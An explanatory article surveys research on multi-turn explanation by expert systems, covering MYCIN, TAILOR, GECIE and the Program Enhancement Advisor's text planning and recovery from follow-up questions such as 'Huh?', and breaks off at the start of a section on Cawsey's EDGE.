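# Explanation as dialogue: how an explainer adapts to its user and answers follow-up questions

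## What an explainer must do when one answer is not enough

Explanation as dialogue is a field of research, mostly within artificial intelligence, on explanations that take more than one turn. The *explainee*, the person who receives the explanation, can ask again, and the *explainer*, the person or system that gives it, can try something else. When the explainer is a system, the explainee is also called the *user*. A *follow-up question* is any question or sign of not understanding that depends on what came before it, such as "Why?" or "Huh?" The field grew up in the 1980s around programs that gave expert advice. These programs could print the reasons for their advice, but they offered little help to a user who could not follow the printout.

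*Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models* (Moore and Paris, 1992) includes a conversation that Johanna Moore recorded between a student and a teacher. The student had to write a calculator program for arithmetic with the operator between the numbers, as in 3 + 4. The program was to keep two stacks (piles from which it always takes the top item first), one for numbers and one for operators, and the student did not know what kind of data the operator stack should hold. The teacher thought characters would be the natural choice, but also suggested giving each operator a code number, from 1 for plus and 2 for minus up to 5 for exponentiation. The student asked whether plus and minus weren't both 1. They both have precedence 1, but precedence is a separate numbering that determines which operation the calculator carries out first. The teacher explained that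 the program would store code and precedence in two separate variables, and the student replied, "Oh... uh... uh...".

That reply contained no question, but the teacher took it as a request for help and described a second method, a routine that takes an operator and returns its precedence. The student could then be more specific, saying that characters can't go on a stack of integers. A little later the student asked whether to store the operator or the precedence. The teacher answered "the operator", and the student asked "Only?". The teacher explained that you can always find the precedence from the operator, but not the operator from the precedence, since plus and minus have the same precedence.

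Moore and Paris point out that the teacher began without a full picture of the student, or he would have given the longer explanation the first time. The conversation still worked because the student kept signalling confusion and the teacher kept responding. From dialogues like this, they concluded that experts lack detailed, correct models of the people they advise, and that those people often cannot pinpoint what they have missed. Instead, they mumble, hesitate, repeat the expert's last few words or just say they don't understand.

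It is less clear that people treat computers this way. In *Explanation and dialogue*, a review of the field, Gilbert (1989) reports that explanation occurs throughout recorded conversations between people, but that computer users seldom ask for it, even in experiments where a hidden human played the machine. Gilbert suggests that users don't ask because they don't expect a useful reply, and that the systems of the time mostly justified that expectation. If so, the rarity of such requests is poor evidence that one answer was enough for users.

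### What MYCIN could explain

The systems Gilbert had in mind descend from MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infectious diseases. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to individual cases, and it stored that knowledge as if-then rules. Its explanations started as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, reports that Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the rule under consideration in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. The group then saw that an English version would at least partly explain to a physician why the program requested a given piece of information. This led to two commands, WHY and HOW.

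Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example of both in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. At question 15 of a consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists three facts already established, such as the organism's rod shape, and prints the rule that needs the answer: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up one goal, and the program replies that it needs the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down, to how MYCIN established a fact. When the user types HOW for the organism's relation to oxygen, MYCIN cites the rule that settled it. For the result of the gram stain, a laboratory test, it replies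 "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

MYCIN generated its English from templates, which are sentences with blanks. Its rules were built from about 60 standard blocks, each with its own template, and the program filled in the blanks from the rule it was translating. Other systems used canned text, whole sentences that a programmer wrote in advance. Scott and colleagues note that templates make it easier to keep the English up to date, because a new rule made from the standard blocks needs no new text.

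But neither technique can explain the same thing a second way. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of a later project at the University of Southern California, calls what such systems produce "one-shot" explanations. A *one-shot explanation* is a single explanation that allows no feedback or further questions. The system has only one wording for each item and keeps no record of how it put that wording together, so it cannot work out which part the user didn't follow. It also ignores context. MYCIN's builders concede that it had "no sense of dialogue" and that users had to state the subject of every question in full, although the builders found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on the user's knowledge, the patient's data and the earlier discussion. MYCIN always treated a second "Why?" as a question about the next goal up, whereas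 most people who ask "Why?" again, Paris observes, are asking about the last thing they heard.

Some of what users wanted to know was not in the program, so better handling of language could not have supplied it. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, retells an example from William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching. One rule bars prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. The rule does not include the reason, which is that the drug discolours young children's teeth, so MYCIN could not explain the age limit to a student who asked about it. The expert who wrote the rule knew the reason but left it out because the program could reach correct advice without it. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, makes the general point that translating a program's code into English can show a user what the program does, but not the knowledge that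 justifies the code, because that knowledge is needed only while someone is writing the code and is never recorded in it.

### Fitting the answer to the user in advance

Southwick adds that systems like MYCIN give every user the same answer, whether novice or designer. The obvious remedy was to work out beforehand what a particular user needs and get the explanation right the first time. To do this, a system needs a *user model*, a record of its assumptions about the user's knowledge, goals and state.

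TAILOR, a program that describes devices such as telephones, adapts its descriptions to the user's expertise. For *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise*, Paris (1988) began by comparing how machines are described in adult encyclopedias and a mechanics' service manual with how they are described in junior encyclopedias, school textbooks and a car manual for beginners. Texts for knowledgeable readers mostly describe an object's parts and their properties, while texts for beginners mostly trace the process by which it works. The texts thus differed in the kind of information they gave, whereas earlier systems had assumed that expertise governs the amount of detail. Paris's explanation is that novices, unlike experts, can't work out from a list of parts how the parts interact.

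TAILOR's two descriptions of a microphone follow this pattern. The expert learns that the microphone has a disc-shaped aluminium diaphragm, clamped at its edges, and a doubly-resonant system with a carbon chamber and an air chamber. The novice learns that sound waves hit the diaphragm and make it vibrate, that its forward movement compresses some granules, which lowers their resistance and raises the current, and that the reverse happens when the diaphragm springs back. Neither text is a shortened version of the other. For users in between, TAILOR switches method part by part. For a user who knows about loudspeakers but not microphones, it describes a telephone by its parts and traces the process only when it reaches the transmitter. It can produce eight different descriptions of one type of telephone.

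TAILOR's weakness is that someone has to supply its user model, either as a label of naive or expert or as a list of the objects and basic concepts the user knows. Wolz and Kaiser (1988), in *An Automated Consultant for Interactive Environments*, considered such labels too coarse, since a person may be good at sending messages to groups but bad at editing them. Their program GECIE, which answers questions about an electronic mail system, therefore tracks which tasks and commands each user has encountered. This more detailed model takes more work, and they too planned to build it by hand for their tests.

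Moore and Paris argue that hand-crafting a detailed model of every user takes too long and invites error, and that there was reason to doubt a program could acquire such a model by itself. Their objection carries weight because Cécile Paris had built TAILOR. Gilbert is more pessimistic. He argues that an ordinary session with a computer reveals so little about the user that a program can choose only among a few crude types, and that the more ambitious models, which try to infer a user's plans, assume that users have stable plans. He thinks people manage without such models. Outside special settings such as teaching, a speaker assumes that the hearer knows whatever is needed and leaves it to the hearer to object.

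Moore and Paris would still keep the user model. Their system would use what it knows about the user, make assumptions about the rest, and rely on follow-up questions to reveal mistakes. The model can then be much less complete and accurate, but the user has to notice when something is wrong. Follow-up questions can repair confusion that the user is aware of, but someone who has misunderstood an explanation and is satisfied with it will not ask.

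### Nine requirements

In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) listed what they thought any explaining component of an expert system must do. They based the list on studies of how people explain things and on their own experience building such a system.

1. *Fidelity.* An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, or users have no grounds to trust it. The program should therefore compose its text from the same knowledge that it uses to solve problems. If a programmer changes a dosage rule, a canned sentence will go on giving the old dose.
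2. *Knowledge from multiple sources.* Users ask about terms, facts, methods and the events of the current case, and no single store of knowledge covers them all. "Why is it important to know this lab value?" calls for a general medical principle and also for a record of how the program applied it.
3. *Naturalness.* Explanations often run to several sentences, which must hang together in the ways people expect, and so must the successive answers in a dialogue. A doctor in one transcript, talking about migraine, uses the word "prophylactically" and defines it in the next sentence.
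4. *Responsiveness.* Because advice-seekers often fail to understand, the system must answer follow-up questions or offer an alternative explanation. The teacher did this when the student asked "Only?".
5. *Flexibility.* The system needs several *explanation strategies*, or ways of explaining one thing, because any of them may fail and because different users need different angles. It might define a concept, give examples of it, or compare it with something familiar.
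6. *Sensitivity.* The user's knowledge and goals, the problem at hand and the previous dialogue should all shape the explanation, since an answer that ignores them may be useless or repeat old ground. Asked what the mail command "type" does, GECIE introduces it to a newcomer, tells a user who knows "print" that the two are synonyms, and briefly reminds someone who has used it before.
7. *Extensibility.* Designers cannot foresee every kind of question, so they must be able to add new kinds easily. MYCIN could not tell a user whether two organisms were the same; the user had to ask for the identity of each and compare.
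8. *Portability.* Moore and Paris were working on a shell, a framework for building expert systems in many fields, and it could include only strategies that suit any field. Builders had to be able to add their own. The shell served for finding faults in a space station and for advising on drugs in cardiac intensive care.
9. *Adaptive capabilities.* The system should revise its strategies and learn new ones from its dealings with users, since strategies fixed in advance may turn out to suit them badly. If users keep replying "Huh?" to definitions, it might start with examples.

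The last item was a goal. In the system that Moore and Paris described a year later, the preferences used to choose between strategies were set by hand and did not change during a dialogue.

Most of these requirements would also apply to a system that gave each user only one answer. Responsiveness, flexibility and sensitivity make an explanation a dialogue, and they depend on one another. A responsive system with only one strategy can only repeat itself when the user says "Huh?" One with many strategies that ignores the previous dialogue may pick the strategy that has just failed. A system that adapts to the user but cannot receive feedback cannot correct its first estimate. TAILOR is close to this last case. It fits its text to the user's knowledge (though not to the user's goals, which Paris deliberately left aside) and updates its user model after each description. If the user is still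 puzzled, it offers the detail it had left out for brevity. That helps a user who wants more of the same explanation, but not one who needs a different explanation, as the student with the operator stack did.

To meet all three requirements, a system must keep a *dialogue history* that records more than the words it and the user have said. A follow-up like "Huh?" doesn't identify the problem. To respond sensibly, the system has to find the part of its last answer that probably failed, so it needs a record of what each part was for and what it assumed about the user. Moore and Paris built a text planner that stores this information in a *text plan*, a tree of the goals, strategies and assumptions behind an explanation. Gilbert draws a similar requirement from the study of ordinary conversation, where people constantly repair misunderstandings. Repair requires that both parties can tell as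 they go whether the communication is succeeding, that the hearer can connect the repair to the trouble, and that both can return to where they were. When the explainer checks whether the communication is succeeding, this is called *monitoring*.

Fidelity, however, limits what an explainer may change when it adapts. It may reorder the material, choose plainer words, switch from definition to example, or leave out what the user already knows. The two microphone descriptions differ in nearly every sentence, yet TAILOR drew both from the same facts. Leaving material out can even improve an explanation. Southwick notes that some expert-system rules exist only for housekeeping or speed, and these appear in MYCIN-style explanations although nobody needs them to follow the reasoning.

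An explainer may not, however, give a reason that played no part in reaching the conclusion. Suppose a program holds only the bare tetracycline rule, and someone adds a canned sentence about teeth. The sentence is medically correct, and a worried parent would find it far more satisfying than the rule. But it is false as an account of why the program gave its advice, because the program would have given the same advice whatever the drug did to teeth. The temptation to add such a reason is strongest when the aim is to persuade, which MYCIN's builders list among the purposes of explanation. Southwick warns that an explanation can leave users happy with a conclusion while leaving out what they would need to refute it. His test is whether the user can act on the conclusion or dispute it. That seems the right test, because tailoring an explanation makes users more satisfied whether or not the explanation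 is true.

### Explaining a subject and explaining a prediction

How much fidelity requires depends on what is being explained. Southwick distinguishes explaining a phenomenon from explaining a line of reasoning. If a dog comes in soaking wet, rain may explain why it is wet, but not how somebody concluded that it had rained. The two kinds of explanation can be similar, as in his example of a car-repair program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. The program can explain that the filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, or that the user reported a spluttering engine and it has a rule linking this symptom to the filter. Southwick counts both as ways to explain the program's reasoning, but the first is a fact about engines and would be true even if the program had never run.

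The teacher with the operator stack and TAILOR both explain a subject, whereas MYCIN's WHY explains the system itself. In current work, that system is usually a machine-learning model, a program that has derived its own numerical rules from examples and uses them to predict, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan. Such a model has no English-like rules to print, so researchers describe its behaviour in other ways. *Feature importance* measures how much each input contributed to a prediction. Income might have counted heavily, for example, and age hardly at all. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction. For example, the model would have predicted repayment if the applicant's income had been somewhat higher. A *large language model*, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can converse freely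 and can be either the explainer or the model that needs explaining.

Either kind of explanation can prompt a "Why?", but an explainer has more freedom in answering one than the other. Any true account of microphones, from any source, can help a student who doesn't see why a diaphragm makes a current vary. An applicant who asks why income mattered so much is asking about one particular model. "Lenders worry about people with low incomes" may be true and reassuring, but the model may have weighed income for some other reason, or given it far less weight than the answer implies.

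## The Program Enhancement Advisor: recovering from "Huh?"

Moore and Paris tried to meet their requirements with a text planner, which they demonstrated in the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), a system that helps programmers improve the style of their Lisp programs. The user gives PEA a program and chooses whether to improve its readability, efficiency or maintainability (how easy it will be to change later). PEA then recommends changes, and the user can ask questions after each one. It looks only at style and does not try to work out what the program is for.

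Moore and Paris's sample dialogue is about two Lisp functions that store values. SETQ stores a value in an ordinary variable, so (SETQ X 1) gives X the value 1. SETF can do the same, but it can also store a value in other places, such as one half of a pair. The user asks for more readability and maintainability, and PEA recommends replacing (SETQ X 1) with (SETF X 1). When the user asks "Why?", PEA answers that it is applying transformations to make the program more maintainable, and that a transformation does this when the new construct has a more general use than the old one. It adds that SETF can assign a value to any "generalized variable", whereas SETQ can assign one only to a simple variable. The user types "Huh?" and PEA defines a generalized variable. When the user types "Huh?" again, PEA gives two examples.

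The answer to "Why?" explains a piece of advice and has to report PEA's real reasons for it, whereas the answers to "Huh?" explain a concept in Lisp.

### Advice that keeps its reasons

A conventional expert system for this job would contain the rule "replace SETQ with SETF" without the reason for it, just as MYCIN had an age limit for tetracycline without recording why. PEA avoids this because it runs on Explainable Expert Systems (EES), the framework described in Paris's final report. In EES, the builders supply general principles and facts about the field, and a component called the program writer derives the specific rules from them and records every step.

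Paris traces the derivation of the SETQ rule. The derivation starts from a general principle: to enhance a characteristic of a program, apply transformations that enhance that characteristic. For maintainability, this becomes "apply transformations that enhance maintainability". The program writer has no method to do this directly, so it uses facts about Lisp to restate the goal. It first divides the transformations into local ones, which it can find by examining a single expression, and distributed ones, which require examining several places in the program. For the local ones, it then substitutes the definition of "enhances maintainability", which is that the replacement has a more general use than what it replaces. Finally, it lists the individual transformations that fit the definition, including SETQ-to-SETF. The record of these steps, called the design history, is a tree with "enhance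 program" at the top and particular replacements at the bottom.

PEA derives its answer to "Why?" from this tree. If the builders change a definition, the program writer derives the rules again and the explanations change with them. Paris concludes that explanations in EES are "always guaranteed to be accurate". That is a fair description of how they relate to the program, but it does not make the advice good. According to a footnote in the same report, some readers may not think SETF makes a program easier to maintain. Those readers are still better off than MYCIN's users were, because PEA shows them the definition of maintainability it used, and they can dispute it.

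### Plan operators and text plans

When PEA has something to communicate, it gives its text planner a *communicative goal*, a description of the effect that the text should have on the user. The user should come to want the replacement, for example, or to know what a generalized variable is. The planner looks for a way to achieve the goal in a library of explanation strategies, which Moore and Paris derived from studying how people explain things. Each strategy takes the form of a *plan operator* with four parts. Two operators do most of the work at the start of the sample dialogue:

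| Part | What it contains | Operator for recommending an act | Operator for persuading someone to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The goal that the operator can achieve | The hearer wants to do the act | The hearer accepts the case for the act |
| Constraints | The conditions for using it | The recommendation is the main point of the text, not supporting material | The act is a step towards some goal, and the hearer has that goal |
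| Nucleus | A subgoal for the main point | Recommend the act | Motivate the act by that goal |
| Satellites | Subgoals for supporting material, required or optional | Optional: persuade the hearer; make the hearer able to do the act | None |

The planner picks an operator, turns its nucleus and satellites into new goals, finds operators for those, and continues until it reaches single acts of informing or recommending. A separate program, Penman, then puts each act into English.

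PEA has a terse mode, in which the planner skips optional satellites, and a verbose mode, in which it includes them unless the user model or the dialogue history shows they aren't needed. The sample dialogue uses terse mode, so PEA at first produces only the recommendation. When the user asks "Why?", PEA adopts the goal of persuading the user, one of the satellites it skipped.

The terms nucleus and satellite come from Rhetorical Structure Theory, an account of what makes a text coherent. It defines about 25 relations between neighbouring stretches of text, such as motivation and evidence. Earlier text generators used stock outlines, which reproduce the usual order of material in a kind of text but leave out what each part is for. Paris argues that this omission does little harm in a one-shot explanation but becomes a serious limitation once the user can reply.

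PEA's planner builds a text plan that records the purpose of each part of an answer. For the answer to "Why?", the goal at the top of the tree is to persuade the user to make the replacement, and the goal below it is to motivate the replacement by maintainability. To do this, PEA tells the user that it is trying to enhance maintainability and explains how the replacement helps. The explanation defines a maintainability-enhancing transformation, then contrasts the uses of SETQ and SETF to show that replacing one with the other fits the definition. Every branch ends in a piece of the English text. The plan also lists the planner's assumptions about the user and the strategies it could have used but didn't. PEA stores the whole tree in its dialogue history.

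### What PEA records about the user

The user model can record the user's goals, the tasks the user can carry out, the concepts the user is familiar with, and the facts the user believes. It is an *overlay*, meaning that everything in it is also in the system's own knowledge. PEA can therefore record that a user has or lacks some part of that knowledge, but it cannot record anything else the user may think.

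Some entries exist before the user does anything. PEA assumes ten things about every user, including that they know what a function, a symbol and a storage location are. Moore and Paris call this the canonical user. Stereotypes can add more. In an expert system for digital circuits, the stereotype for system developers includes the concept of an output terminal, while the one for novices includes only the simpler concept of an output. The system cannot recognise a novice, so someone has to specify the stereotype at the start. More specific information about the individual overrides the stereotype.

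PEA gets other entries from the program that the user wants to improve. It scans the code once and, for every function it recognises, assumes that the user knows the function, its use and the concepts involved in that use. A program containing (SETQ X 1) therefore adds four concepts: SETQ, assigning, value and simple variable. The user in the sample dialogue had also used CAR and CDR, functions that fetch the first and second halves of a pair, so the scan yields eight concepts altogether. Someone had to write the user models for TAILOR and GECIE by hand, whereas PEA collects most of its information about an individual automatically. This information isn't very reliable, though, because, as Moore and Paris acknowledge, the user may have used a function incorrectly, in which case PEA overestimates what they know.

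The rest of the model comes from the dialogue. When the user asks for readability and maintainability, PEA records both as goals. The model then has twenty entries, but "generalized variable" is not one of them.

PEA infers nothing from the user's later questions. Moore and Paris considered having it mark a concept as known whenever the user hears a definition and asks nothing further, but thought someone should first study what this silence indicates. Their caution seems right, given Gilbert's report that computer users seldom ask for explanations anyway.

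### Why PEA may guess about the user but not about Lisp

An operator can have constraints about Lisp or about the user. The planner rejects an operator at once if the knowledge base does not satisfy a constraint about Lisp, but if the user model does not satisfy a constraint about the user, the planner may keep the operator and record the assumption that the constraint holds. Moore and Paris assume the knowledge base is correct but expect the user model to have gaps, so a missing entry does not show that the user lacks the knowledge.

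If PEA wrongly assumes that the user knows a term, the text will be true but unclear, and the user can object. But if PEA wrongly assumed that a replacement served some goal, the text would be false, and a user who came for advice would have trouble noticing.

Both kinds of constraint appear in the persuading operator. The first requires a goal that the replacement helps to achieve, and the planner finds six in the design history, from "apply the SETQ-to-SETF transformation" up to "enhance the program". The second requires the user to have that goal. The user model contains two of the six: enhancing the program, which PEA attributes to all its users, and enhancing maintainability, which this user asked for. The planner keeps the other four but marks each with the assumption that the user shares it. It then chooses maintainability, the more specific of the two goals that need no assumption,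 to avoid explaining reasoning that the user already follows.

PEA makes the assumption that leads to the first "Huh?" only when it puts its plan into words. Until then, the planner has handled the use of SETF as a single unit. When it unpacks this unit to build a sentence, it finds that the sentence will mention assigning, a value and a generalized variable. Of these, only "generalized variable" is missing from the user model. In terse mode, PEA uses the term anyway, records with that sentence in the text plan that it has assumed the user knows the term, and waits for a reaction.

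In verbose mode, PEA would define the term at once. In one such answer, which Moore and Paris published in 1991, PEA recommends the replacement, contrasts the two functions and defines a generalized variable in one sentence. They also mention a third option that PEA lacks, which is to ask whether the user knows the term and then either explain it or switch to a strategy that doesn't need it. Defining every doubtful term burdens users who already know it, and asking interrupts them. Leaving the term undefined, as terse mode does, means a confused user needs an extra turn to get an explanation, so it makes sense only if users actually say "Huh?" when they are lost.

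### The first "Huh?"

When the user types "Huh?", PEA searches the text plan of its last answer for something that could have gone wrong. It finds the note about "generalized variable" and adopts the goal that the user should know this concept. The search is easy here because the plan contains only one assumption.

PEA has five ways to describe a concept, and two of them fail their constraints here. It can't use an analogy, for example, because its knowledge base contains no sibling of "generalized variable" to compare it with. That leaves three:

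- *By superclass.* PEA names the wider class that the concept belongs to and the features that set it apart. A generalized variable is a storage location that an access function can name. (An access function, such as CAR, picks out a stored item.)
- *By abstraction.* PEA starts from a narrower concept that the user knows and widens it, going from simple variables to generalized ones.
- *By example.* PEA gives instances that the user knows, here the two halves of a pair.

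To choose between them, the planner gives each candidate five scores, using five selection heuristics:

- *Assumptions:* how many assumptions about the user the candidate requires.
- *User model:* how many concepts it would mention that the user already knows.
- *Coherence:* how many concepts it would mention that have already come up in the dialogue.
- *Specificity:* how specific its constraints are, according to its place in a list of the candidates that runs from the most general to the most specific.
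- *Verbosity:* how many subgoals it has in its nucleus and required satellites, as an estimate of length.

The planner divides each count by the highest count among the candidates, and each place in the specificity list by the number of candidates, so no score exceeds 1. It then multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁ × assumptions + w₂ × user model + w₃ × coherence + w₄ × specificity + w₅ × verbosity

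A weight has a size between 0 and 1. It is positive if the planner should prefer candidates with a high score on that heuristic and negative if it should avoid them. Moore and Paris give the example of a −0.9 weight for assumptions, which makes the planner strongly avoid them. Because the scores are relative, even one assumption lowers a candidate's overall score by the full 0.9 if no other candidate needs more than one.

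The first two heuristics are related, but a candidate strategy can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose two strategies each mention a single familiar concept, but one assumes nothing and the other assumes that the user knows a second concept. They tie on the user-model score and differ only on the assumption score.

For "generalized variable", none of the three strategies needs an assumption. Description by abstraction would mention four concepts from the user model (simple variable, storage location, symbol and access function), and the other two strategies would mention two each. The user-model scores are therefore 2/4, 4/4 and 2/4. Moore and Paris treat the remaining three heuristics as tied. They do not give the weights used in the dialogue, so the calculation below takes their example of −0.9 for assumptions and an invented weight of 0.6 for the user model, purely as an illustration:

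| Strategy | Assumptions (weight −0.9) | User model (weight 0.6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By superclass | 0 | 2/4 | 0.30 |
| By abstraction | 0 | 4/4 | 0.60 |
| By example | 0 | 2/4 | 0.30 |

PEA chooses abstraction, and under these conditions it would do so with any positive weight on the user model. It then describes simple variables to the user as storage locations with symbols for names, generalises this to locations that any access function can name, and calls these generalized variables.

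The result could change more easily if the other heuristics are not tied. Suppose examples needed half as many subgoals as the other two strategies, giving verbosity scores of 1, 1 and 1/2, and the weight on verbosity were −0.7. The totals would then be −0.40 for superclass, −0.10 for abstraction and −0.05 for example, so the user would have got the examples first. Such a weight is plausible, given that Moore and Paris suggest PEA should avoid long answers for novices because a longer text is more likely to contain something unfamiliar.

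The user-model heuristic favors texts that mention more of what the user knows. This also has the odd side effect of favoring dense texts, such as one that relates a new concept to four old ones in three sentences.

### The second "Huh?"

This time the text plan contains no assumptions, since everything in the definition was in the user model. PEA concludes that the plan's top goal, that the user know the concept, has failed. It goes back to the strategies it listed as untried, superclass and example.

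After a failure, PEA uses a separate set of *recovery heuristics* to choose what to try next, rather than automatically taking the runner-up from the previous round, which had tied with the first choice on the scores that Moore and Paris report. Under the heuristic that applies here, PEA tries examples next if the failed goal was to make the user know a concept. It replies that the car of a cons (the first half of a pair) is a generalized variable named by the function CAR, and that the cdr (the second half) is another, named by the function CDR. It can use these examples because CAR and CDR were in the user's program.

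Unlike MYCIN and TAILOR, PEA has changed the kind of explanation, as the teacher did for the student with the operator stack.

A third "Huh?" would have been harder to deal with. The only remaining strategy was description by superclass, which would define a generalized variable as a storage location that an access function can name. The user had already heard that in the description by abstraction. Separate strategies in the library can thus produce much the same text.

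### When the user model is wrong

PEA recovered quickly from the first "Huh?" because its user model didn't include the concept "generalized variable." The planner had to record an assumption that the user knew the concept, and PEA used that record to find the problem. If the model had wrongly listed the concept as known, there would have been no recorded assumption for PEA to find.

An error like that could easily occur. PEA marks users as knowing every concept involved in using any function in their code, so a single SETF copied from a colleague would add "generalized variable" to its model of the user.

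According to Moore and Paris, PEA would then have no assumption to question, so it would conclude that the top-level goal had failed and try to replan the entire explanation. If it had no other strategies, it would show the user a menu of follow-up questions it could answer about its last explanation, including "What is a generalized variable?"

The menu is a sensible last resort. Users don't have to phrase a question, although they still have to recognise the one they need. Replanning is less certain to help, because another strategy may use the same term. The 1991 answer persuades the user differently, by contrasting the two functions directly, but it also mentions generalized variables. It defines them only because the concept was missing from the user model.

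The sample dialogue also contains a possible error of this kind. "Access function" is one of the ten things that PEA assumes every user knows. The term appears in the definition and the examples, and it would have appeared in a description by superclass. All three strategies would therefore have failed for a user who didn't understand access functions. PEA had recorded no assumption that would lead it to the cause, because the planner treats entries in the user model as fact, although this one is also a guess.

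A false entry in PEA's user model does more damage than a missing one. In terse mode, a missing entry leads to at most one "Huh?", but a false entry removes the clue PEA needs to repair the explanation, so it would be safer to assume users know too little than too much.

### Short questions and pointing

"Why?" is more specific than "Huh?", but it can still be ambiguous. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, proposed that a system should use its record of goals, plans and assumptions to interpret such questions. Paris gives an example from a slightly different version of the SETQ dialogue. PEA has said that it is trying to enhance maintainability by applying transformations that enhance maintainability, and that SETQ-to-SETF is such a transformation. The user, who has already asked "Why?" once, asks it again. Paris lists three possible meanings:

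- Why does SETQ-to-SETF enhance maintainability?
- Why is PEA using such transformations to enhance maintainability?
- Why is PEA trying to enhance maintainability at all?

MYCIN, which always moved up to the next goal, would have chosen the last reading. That would be odd here, since the user had asked for maintainability at the start. PEA chooses the first, because its text plan shows that the statement about SETQ-to-SETF came last, so it is the current focus. PEA answers with the definition of a maintainability-enhancing transformation and the uses of the two functions. It finds the meaning of the question in the stored text plan, and the answer in the step of the stored design history where the program writer substituted the definition.

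Users can also avoid the ambiguity by pointing. Moore and Swartout (1990), in *Pointing*, observe that follow-up questions are hard for a program to interpret because they often mix references to the earlier explanation with references to the subject, as in "Is the second kind you mentioned the one that CAR uses?" In their interface, the user highlights the part of the explanation that needs clarifying, and PEA displays a menu of the questions someone might ask about it at that point in the dialogue. The user then picks a question instead of having to phrase one.

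The interface works only if the program has a record of what the highlighted words stand for and why they are there. The text plan provides that record, which canned text lacks. *Dynamic Generation of Follow up Question Menus* (Mittal and Moore, 1995) later applied the idea to a system that gives patients medical information, and dealt with the problem of keeping the menus short. Pointing suits users who can tell where they got lost, but others still need to be able to ask "Huh?"

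### Avoiding repetition

PEA should not repeat its answer when a user asks the same question again. Moore (1993), in *Indexing and Exploiting a Discourse History to Generate Context-Sensitive Explanations*, describes how PEA avoids this by searching its dialogue history for an earlier occurrence of the communicative goal behind the question. If it finds one, it looks up the strategy it used then and selects a different one.

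Moore considered this a limited ability, because earlier explanations should affect every later answer, not only the answers to repeated questions and to "Why?" and "Huh?" Human tutors often refer back deliberately, with phrases like "As explained before". Moore therefore extended the planner for two later systems. The extended planner indexed each part of an explanation by its goal and by the things discussed, so it could find relevant earlier passages without searching everything.

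One of these systems tells patients about migraine drugs. When the user asks about Inderal, it says that the drug is for prophylactic treatment and defines the term. When the user then asks about Elavil, it begins with "Like Inderal", leaves out the definition, and compares the two drugs' side effects.

The other system was for SHERLOCK, which trains technicians to find faults in aircraft electronics. An algorithm by James Rosenblum looks for earlier actions by the student that resemble the one under discussion, so that the explanation can refer back to them. Moore compared its choices with those of a human tutor in records from eight sessions, which contained 154 student actions and 30 requests to justify the tutor's assessment of an action. The tutor had pointed out similarities to earlier actions in eight of the answers, and in all eight the algorithm selected the same actions as most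 similar. In three cases it proposed a similarity that the tutor had not mentioned, and an expert tutor judged all three correct and useful for teaching. These are good results on a small sample, but they don't show that students understood more when the system referred to their earlier actions, and the test did not involve PEA.

### Limits and missing evidence

PEA's selection heuristics have hand-set weights that stay fixed, so a user who keeps rejecting abstract definitions will get another one for the next new concept if the weights favour it. For later work, Moore and Paris suggest letting users state preferences such as "be brief", adjusting the weights in response to feedback, or using a different set for each class of user.

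A more basic limit is that PEA cannot detect misconceptions. Its overlay model cannot represent a false belief, such as the student's confusion of code numbers with precedences. If a user mistook a generalized variable for one that every part of a program can use and typed "OK", PEA would move on.

PEA also limits users to asking questions in a subset of English, answering its questions, or typing "OK" or "Huh?" They can't respond until an explanation is complete, whereas Alison Cawsey's EDGE system accepts interruptions.

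PEA generated the sample dialogues, which shows that the mechanism works but not that it helps users. Moore and Paris present no experiment in which Lisp programmers used PEA, and the two "Huh?"s in their dialogue serve to demonstrate two methods of recovery, so it is unknown whether a confused programmer would have understood the examples. Paris's report also lists prototypes in other fields, including one for diagnosing faults in local computer networks, and the adoption of the text planner by several research groups. Moore and Paris add that they could reuse many of their plan operators across fields. All this supports their claim that the design is portable, but it doesn't show whether users understood the explanations.

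Cawsey made a similar complaint in her review of *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, Moore's 1995 book about this work. She recommended the book warmly and found its general approach well argued, though some details of the text plans and of how the system represents the user seemed ad hoc to her. Her main criticism was that Moore tended to assume that spoken explanations between people are the right model for a computer's explanations, and that explanations which adapt more to the user must be more effective. Cawsey thought specialists in human-computer interaction might doubt both assumptions, particularly as the book did not discuss evaluation and Moore had done little to find out what users wanted.

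The first presumption affects PEA's whole design, since Moore and Paris based their requirements largely on recorded conversations between people. Their own pointing interface suggests that human conversation is an incomplete model, because a menu of all the questions one could ask about a phrase is useful on a screen but has no counterpart in ordinary conversation. An experiment could test the second presumption. Cawsey wrote that she and most other researchers in the field had the same weakness, and called for user studies comparing adaptive and non-adaptive systems.

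## EDGE: explaining in small steps and handling interruptions

Cawsey had built her own interactive explainer, EDGE (Explanatory Discourse GEnerator), which teaches people how simple electrical circuits work. PEA prints a complete answer and then waits for a reaction, whereas EDGE prints a sentence or two, pauses so the user can reply, and then decides the details of what comes next. EDGE explains a subject rather than justifying advice or a prediction, so its explanations only have to be true of the circuit.

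Cawsey (1991) observes in *Generating Interactive Explanations* that some information is too complex to present in one chunk. A person explaining it would stop to check that the listener was following, but the text generators of the time could not manage such exchanges within a longer explanation. In her thesis, *Generating Explanatory Discourse* (1989), she argues that one program has to handle both the text and the conversation because each affects the other. How the text should be organised depends on what the user knows, and the program may need to ask a question to find that out.

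### Content planning and dialogue planning

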